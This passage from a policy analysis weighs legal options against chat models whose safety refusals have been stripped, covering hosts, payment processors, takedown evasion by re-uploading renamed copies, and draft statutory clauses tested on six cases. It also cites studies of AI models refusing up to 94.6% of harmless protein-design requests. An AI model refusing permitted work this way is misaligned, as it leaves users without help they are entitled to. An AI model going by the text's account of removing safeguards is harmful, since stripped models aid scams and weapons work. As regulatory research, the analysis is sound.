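A company that runs a stripped model on its own servers can see far more than a site that only stores files. It has each customer's account and payment details and every request, unless it keeps no records, as Abliteration.ai does. Shutting down the service would also cut off every user at once, because no customer has a copy of the model.

The largest example that 10a Labs found is Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones and several that it advertises as uncensored. It commissioned one of the uncensored models from the creator of Dolphin, and that model reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. The model then became public, and other accounts made 73 compressed copies. Shutting down Venice.ai would not remove those copies.

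A company that hosts a chatbot with its refusals removed has no specific duty under American law for the text the chatbot produces. Section 230 would probably protect the company less than it protects a storage site, though, because the company's own model helps write the answers. Australia's much stricter standard requires a service that can generate the most harmful kinds of material to prevent child abuse and pro-terror output, test its models regularly and fix the problems it finds. That standard would probably cover the chatbot if Australians could use it.

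There is some evidence that hosted services yield to regulators. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company whose "nudify" sites received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The company then withdrew access there. Users elsewhere could still reach the sites, and Australians could probably do so by disguising their location.

Hosts also run models for their users. On Hugging Face, visitors can try a model on pages called Spaces without downloading it. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*, a 2026 audit of image-editing Spaces, found evidence of any check on outputs in just 3% of them, and 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual. Failing to check outputs is more serious than storing a bad file, because Hugging Face could check them as they appear.

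### Payment and advertising

Card companies and payment processors know who a merchant is and roughly what it sells, and they can shut down a business faster than a court can. In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them.

According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, volunteers re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model." They also built a separate website where anyone could enter a model's old name, link or hash and find the new copy. Hugging Face could probably have used the same hashes to block those uploads, at least until the volunteers altered the files.

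The payment processors acted without proof that any model was unlawful, and the ban also removed two models of Vladimir Putin, which someone might want for satire. Processors have no general legal duty to police AI models, though California's law on sexual fakes can apply to companies that keep supplying a service that makes them. A similar rule for models stripped of their safeguards should require an official notice first, so that companies do not restrict which models people can buy just to avoid bad publicity.

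Payment controls don't stop hobbyists who give their models away. Advertising rules apply somewhat more widely, because even a free model needs a description for people to find it. A modifier who drops the description to avoid the rule also loses most casual users.

### The modifier in person

Investigators can ask a host for an uploader's email address and connection records. But uploaders can give false names, and many live abroad. Sokhansanj tried to identify the person behind one popular account and found only a probable match in company records.

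A few targeted cases make more sense than broad enforcement, because 22 accounts made 31% of the original modified models (about 1,080), while 61% of modifiers published only one. Suing the 22 would be manageable, but finding several hundred people who each posted a single model would cost far more than it was worth. Modifying a model now takes one command, so others could replace the 22, and a civil order against them would slow new releases but not stop them. For text models, investigators have little to charge a modifier with under current law.

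### Supply from other countries

The 38% figure describes where the original models came from, not where the modifiers live or where the copies are stored. American courts can reach a Chinese model that someone in Texas stripped and stored on an American site, but not a stripped copy of Llama on a Chinese site. 10a Labs did not search the Chinese platforms ModelScope and Gitee, so its count leaves out an unknown amount of foreign supply.

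Legislators have tried two ways of extending bans abroad. Australia's standard applies to a service wherever it is based, which works on a company with an international business to protect. Britain's abuse-image offense covers British nationals and British companies that act abroad. Neither is much use against a foreign host that doesn't care about the Australian or British market.

A government can also block an entire foreign site. China had blocked Hugging Face by late 2023, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. A democracy that did the same would cut its researchers off from millions of lawful models to keep out a few thousand with their safeguards removed, and people who wanted those could still get them by disguising their location.

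### Seizing a switch and deleting a file

When a sheriff seizes 1,000 Glock switches, criminals have 1,000 fewer until somebody makes or imports more. EPA settlements also take illegal devices out of circulation. One required a distributor's officers to forfeit every defeat device they held or had installed on their own vehicles, according to EPA.

If 1,000 people download a model file before it is deleted, 1,000 copies remain, and any of those people can post it again at no cost. Border checks don't help either. According to the British factsheet, customs officers used to find abuse material routinely in luggage, when it came as photographs, tapes and discs.

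The contrast is less sharp now that a cheap 3D printer can make a switch from a downloaded file. But police can still find a printed switch in a car or a pocket, while a model stripped of its safeguards leaves no physical object to find.

### Whether friction deters casual users

Supporters of a ban reply that it does not have to remove every copy. Most people use whatever is easy to find, so removing stripped models from the main sites and from commercial use should discourage the curious and the impulsive. This matters for the people Hadley worries about, who lack the time or ability to find bomb-making instructions by themselves.

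Developers were starting 140 to 188 applications a month by late 2025, up from about 30 in mid-2024. The rise began in mid-2025, as Ollama matured and before the surge in new stripped models that November. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that developers responded more to ease of use than to supply. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts drew 60.6% of downloads and 20 accounts drew 85.8%, so losing a few familiar sources would force many users to look elsewhere.

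Civitai's deletions are the nearest thing to an experiment in enforcing such a ban. The copies that reporters found on Hugging Face amounted to about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted, and nobody could find them there by searching for a celebrity's name. The share that survived may be higher, since volunteers were still uploading and may have used other sites. People who use image models for pornography may also be more or less persistent than people who want help with malware.

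None of this measures harm. American limits on cold medicine closed many small methamphetamine labs without raising the drug's price, and a ban on stripped models could likewise discourage people who modify models on a small scale while leaving the supply intact. A ban also makes the models harder to get for lawful users, who are more likely to give up than someone planning an attack. It is least effective against the most dangerous users, because a group trying to make a biological weapon needs only one copy and has a strong reason to keep looking.

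For less capable models, the case for making them harder to get depends on how many casual users stop looking after a takedown. Hosts have download records that could help estimate that number. A statute could require large hosts to report downloads of a model and its known copies for the months before and after each removal, which would cost them little.

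## A draft rule tried on six cases

Of the three clauses below, the first would ban an item, the second a trade and the third a purpose. They are drafted as American federal law to show where each approach fails, and none is ready to enact.

> **Illustrative item clause.** No person may possess a chat model, or share a copy of it or access to it, knowing that it declines fewer than 300 of the 1,000 requests in the official test.

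> **Illustration: the trade clause.** No person may supply, for payment or free, (a) a program or service whose principal effects include removing a model's safeguards, or (b) a model altered with that effect or access to such a model, if the supplier knows or should know of the effect.

> **Purpose clause (illustration).** No person may remove a model's safeguards, or supply a model without them, if they intend someone to use the model to cause serious harm or know that a recipient plans to do so. Serious harm means death, serious injury or the disabling of an essential service.

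The official test is the 1,000-request behavioral test described earlier. Suppose that breaking the item or purpose clause is a crime, and breaking the trade clause brings only a civil penalty.

The trade clause borrows "a principal effect" from the law on defeat devices. It needs part (b) to cover a stripped model, which has had its safeguards removed but does not remove anything itself. Such a model is more like the altered truck than the tuner.

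### Six cases and their outcomes

1. A researcher strips an open-weight model in a laboratory, measures what it can supply and publishes only the results.
2. A hospital fine-tunes a model on medical questions for its doctors. The model loses so many refusals that it would fail the official test, and nobody notices.
3. A hobbyist strips a model with 8 billion weights and uploads it for free, labeled "uncensored."
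4. A company strips a much larger model and sells access to it, as Abliteration.ai does.
5. A host stores the hobbyist's model and ignores official notices that include its test results.
6. A foreign developer publishes a chat model that it never trained to refuse anything.

Bold marks results that a drafter probably would not want.

| Case | Item clause | Trade clause | Purpose clause |
|---|---|---|---|
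| Researcher | **Liable** | Not liable | Not liable |
| Hospital | Not liable until it learns of the problem | **Probably liable** | Not liable |
| Hobbyist | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Company | Liable | Liable | **Not liable** |
| Host | Liable | **Probably immune** | Not liable |
| Foreign developer | Liable, but out of reach | **Not liable** | Not liable |

The researcher is liable under the item clause because possession for any reason is enough. OpenAI would probably also have been liable for the deliberately dangerous copies of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues trained in the tests described earlier. Banning such work would deprive regulators of some of their best evidence about which models need a ban.

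The hospital commits no offense under the item clause while it is unaware of the problem. Once an employee runs the official test, the hospital knows about the problem and keeping the model becomes a crime, so the hospital is legally safer if nobody tests. The repair deadline suggested earlier would remove most of the incentive to avoid testing.

The trade clause is harsher on the hospital because it covers what the hospital should have known, and the hospital gives its doctors access to the altered model. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on subjects such as covert poisoning and overdose. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, while a medical version called UltraMedical did so for 61.2% and another medical version for 4.8%. Because the results vary so much, a regulator could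 reasonably argue that a hospital should know to check.

The hospital's lawyers could respond by citing *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). It tested models for a different job, controlling robots that attend to patients, and found that UltraMedical fine-tuning consistently improved safety, while three other families of medical models became less safe. Two competent experts could therefore disagree about whether fine-tuning had removed the safeguards from the same kind of model.

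The company escapes the purpose clause because it can say it sells to security teams. If it keeps no record of what customers ask, it never learns that one of them plans an attack. The purpose clause therefore makes it safer for a company not to look at how customers use its model, just as the item clause makes it safer not to test the model.

No one in the six cases would be liable under the purpose clause, though it would cover someone who strips a model's safeguards for a friend who has described a planned shooting. The forum user who recommended a removal tool to a would-be scammer would not be covered, because fraud falls outside the definition of serious harm and recommending a tool is not supplying one.

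The host's liability depends on whether the penalty is criminal or civil. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so the host is liable under the item clause once it learns from the notices how the model behaves. It is probably immune from the trade clause, which is civil, just as eBay was when the government sued it over defeat devices. To make the host liable under that clause, Congress would have to write an exception to Section 230. It could copy the British host rule described earlier, which appears in both *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026), on abuse-image generators, and *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026), on nudify tools.

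Some hosts respond to complaints only in part. Stokel-Walker reported in November that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up. A notice about the hobbyist's original upload would also not inform the host of the compressed copies on other people's pages, so officials would have to list each copy they know of.

The trade clause does not cover the foreign developer because nobody altered the model. The item clause applies, since it depends on how a model behaves and not on its history, but an American prosecutor is unlikely to get the developer into court. In practice the government would send a notice to whichever American host stores the files, so the sixth case would be handled like the fifth.

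### Where each clause fails

The item clause is too broad, and it would cover more than researchers. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 protein-design requests to 19 leading models. A third of the requests concerned harmless human proteins, a third dangerous germs, and a third toxins and the most tightly controlled organisms. Refusal rates for the same requests ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. Three models also failed to refuse a separate set of 15 requests that they should have declined. Nobody had stripped these models, but sharing some of them could be an offense if they scored similarly on the official test.

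The number of refusals is also a poor measure of danger. Grok 4.20 was the best of the 19 models at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones, but it ranked only seventh by the share of requests it refused. On the most dangerous requests, nine of 18 models tended to hedge and then help, which a count of refusals misses.

The rule could count useful harmful answers instead, but those are harder to prove. Other AI models usually grade the answers. According to *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), three AI judges agreed on whether Gemini had refused in 97.7% of the responses they compared, but they agreed much less on whether an answer was unsafe. In a pilot, replacing one judge with another raised the measured rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4%.

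Even the same judge can give different results when its instructions change. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of one judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Across these versions, the measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

A swing of that size could decide a criminal case, since a defendant could be guilty under one wording of the judge's instructions and innocent under another. The medical model that gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of questions gave acceptable ones to the other 38.8%. If every acceptable answer counted as a refusal and the official test gave the same result, the model would pass the 30% limit by 8.8 points.

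Choosing the right subjects can reduce this problem. In Zhang's experiment, rewording changed the results by 39.6 points for copyright but by only 4.3 for chemical and biological requests, probably because people disagree more about what counts as a harmful copyright answer. A statute should therefore list a few weapons subjects. The regulator should publish the judge's exact instructions and test several wordings before anyone relies on a result in court.

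The trade clause is easy to evade, since a company can build an unrestricted chat model from a pretrained version, which has no refusals to remove. The clause also treats similar buyers differently. In tests by Li and colleagues, an unaltered Mistral model gave unsafe answers to 38.9% of the medical questions. A hospital that installs that model complies with the law, while one whose fine-tuning raises Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 1.6% to 30% may have broken it, even though its model is safer.

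The purpose clause has the fairest wording and is the hardest to prove. Prosecutors would mostly use it after an attack, when they have the attacker's messages. A lower standard, such as the "reasonable cause to believe" in drug law, would reach more suppliers, but a hobbyist who had merely read an alarming comment under an upload could also face prison.

### Adding a research exemption

An exemption from the item clause would protect the researcher, on the earlier suggested conditions of keeping the model offline and writing down the purpose beforehand. But anyone can meet those conditions, so the ban on possession would then apply mostly to people who hadn't recorded their purpose.

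A drafter could reasonably drop possession from the clause and ban only sharing. Britain's nudify offense takes this approach. Its abuse-image offense also covers possession, so unlike the nudify offense it needs a defense for people who are sent a generator without asking for it and do not keep it for an unreasonable time.

With possession dropped from the rule, police who found a very dangerous model on a suspect's computer could not charge the suspect with having it, and would need evidence of a plan. This limit is acceptable for most models, because an intact model or a web search would have given the suspect much the same help. It is much less acceptable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

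### Adding a capability threshold

A capability threshold would limit the item clause to models that give clearly more usable help on a listed subject than anything people can already download. The same limit could apply to free supply under the trade clause, while paid suppliers would remain covered at every level of capability.

The regulator would first choose the best freely available models on each subject as a reference. It would then test a new model with its refusals removed, because a developer could otherwise pass by training a dangerous model to refuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also recommends judging an open model by what a well-resourced person could get out of it after altering it. If the new model beat the reference by a set margin, the clause would apply to it and to every copy derived from it.

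Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, helped write this framework, so a developer outside American jurisdiction has accepted in principle that it should judge its models as if someone had already removed their safeguards. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners and later as open weights. However, the framework sets its thresholds by "holistic judgment" across several factors, which may suit a company's internal review but is too vague for a criminal statute.

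The threshold would change several outcomes. The hobbyist's 8-billion-weight model would almost certainly fall below it, as would most models that a hospital could run on its own machines. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that 41% of the stripped models and copies it counted had between 3 billion and 8 billion weights, so the clause would no longer apply to a large part of the trade. Hosts would receive notices about a few models instead of thousands.

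It would also concentrate enforcement on larger models, where stripping matters most. According to Tse and colleagues, the gap between what a model will supply intact and what it can supply once stripped grows with its size.

The most obvious drawback is that small stripped models, the ones most people can run, would stay freely available. They can write scam emails well enough for scammers. A threshold based on weapons also would not protect an impulsive teenager who gets encouragement from a stripped chatbot. Legislators who mainly want to make such models harder to find would give up most of that aim.

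Comparing each new model to the latest one also creates a problem. In an invented example, the best free model solves 40 of 100 biology tasks, the law applies to models that score more than 10 points above the reference, and different companies then release four models in turn.

| Release | Score | Above the latest free model | Above the original 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 56 | 8 | **16** |
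| Third | 64 | 8 | **24** |
| Fourth | 72 | 8 | **32** |

If the law compares each release with the latest free model, it never covers any of them, although the last is far more capable than anything available at the start. Tse and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation, where each release looks acceptable but the total risk grows. If the law instead compares each release with the original 40, it covers every release after the first. But if a covered model is published anyway and spreads, the law will also cover later models that add nothing to what people already have.

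Officials could keep the reference fixed and move it only by a published decision that considers the total change since the last such decision. A regulator would have to make a difficult judgment, and companies will lobby it to move the reference, but at least somebody would be responsible for the decision.

The regulator would also need a measure of capability. One candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories set common limits based partly on it. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A modifier could add such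 skills to a model that had passed, so tests on the listed subjects are a better basis for a conversion law, though they cost more and depend on judges.

The regulator can download an open-weight model and run those tests itself. If a company keeps an altered model on its own servers, the statute would need to give the regulator a right to inspect the weights.

### Adding a certified baseline

A certified baseline, as in vehicle emissions law, would give the trade clause a legal standard in place of whatever safeguards the developer chose. The altered Llama and the unaltered Mistral would have to meet the same standard, so the two hospitals would be treated alike. The baseline would also close the pretrained-model loophole and cover the foreign developer, because the rule against uncertified models applies even to a model that never had safeguards.

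The baseline is the most burdensome of the three changes. A developer would need approval before publishing, which raises the free-speech problem described earlier. Setting up testing and appeals would take months, while new models keep appearing. Foreign developers could ignore the requirement, so American hosts would have to check certificates before accepting uploads. Limiting certification to models above the capability threshold would reduce all of these burdens, but it would leave the two hospitals on unequal terms if their models are small.

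The changes work better together than alone. Suppose the item clause bans only sharing, research exemptions cover transfers between qualified researchers, and the threshold and baseline apply as described:

| Case | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Not liable | Shares nothing |
| Hospital | Not liable for a small model | Supplies it free, below the threshold |
| Hobbyist | Not liable for a small model | Free supply below the threshold |
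| Company | Liable | Sells access to an altered model |
| Host | Liable only above the threshold | Notices give it knowledge |
| Foreign developer | Liable above the threshold | Has no certificate, but is still out of reach |

The hospital would lose this protection if it sold its model to other hospitals, and would then need the reasonable-basis defense in emissions law. The company could also close after a penalty and reopen under another name. Both British offenses address this by making directors and managers personally liable if they consented to the offense or connived in it, and an American trade clause should do the same.
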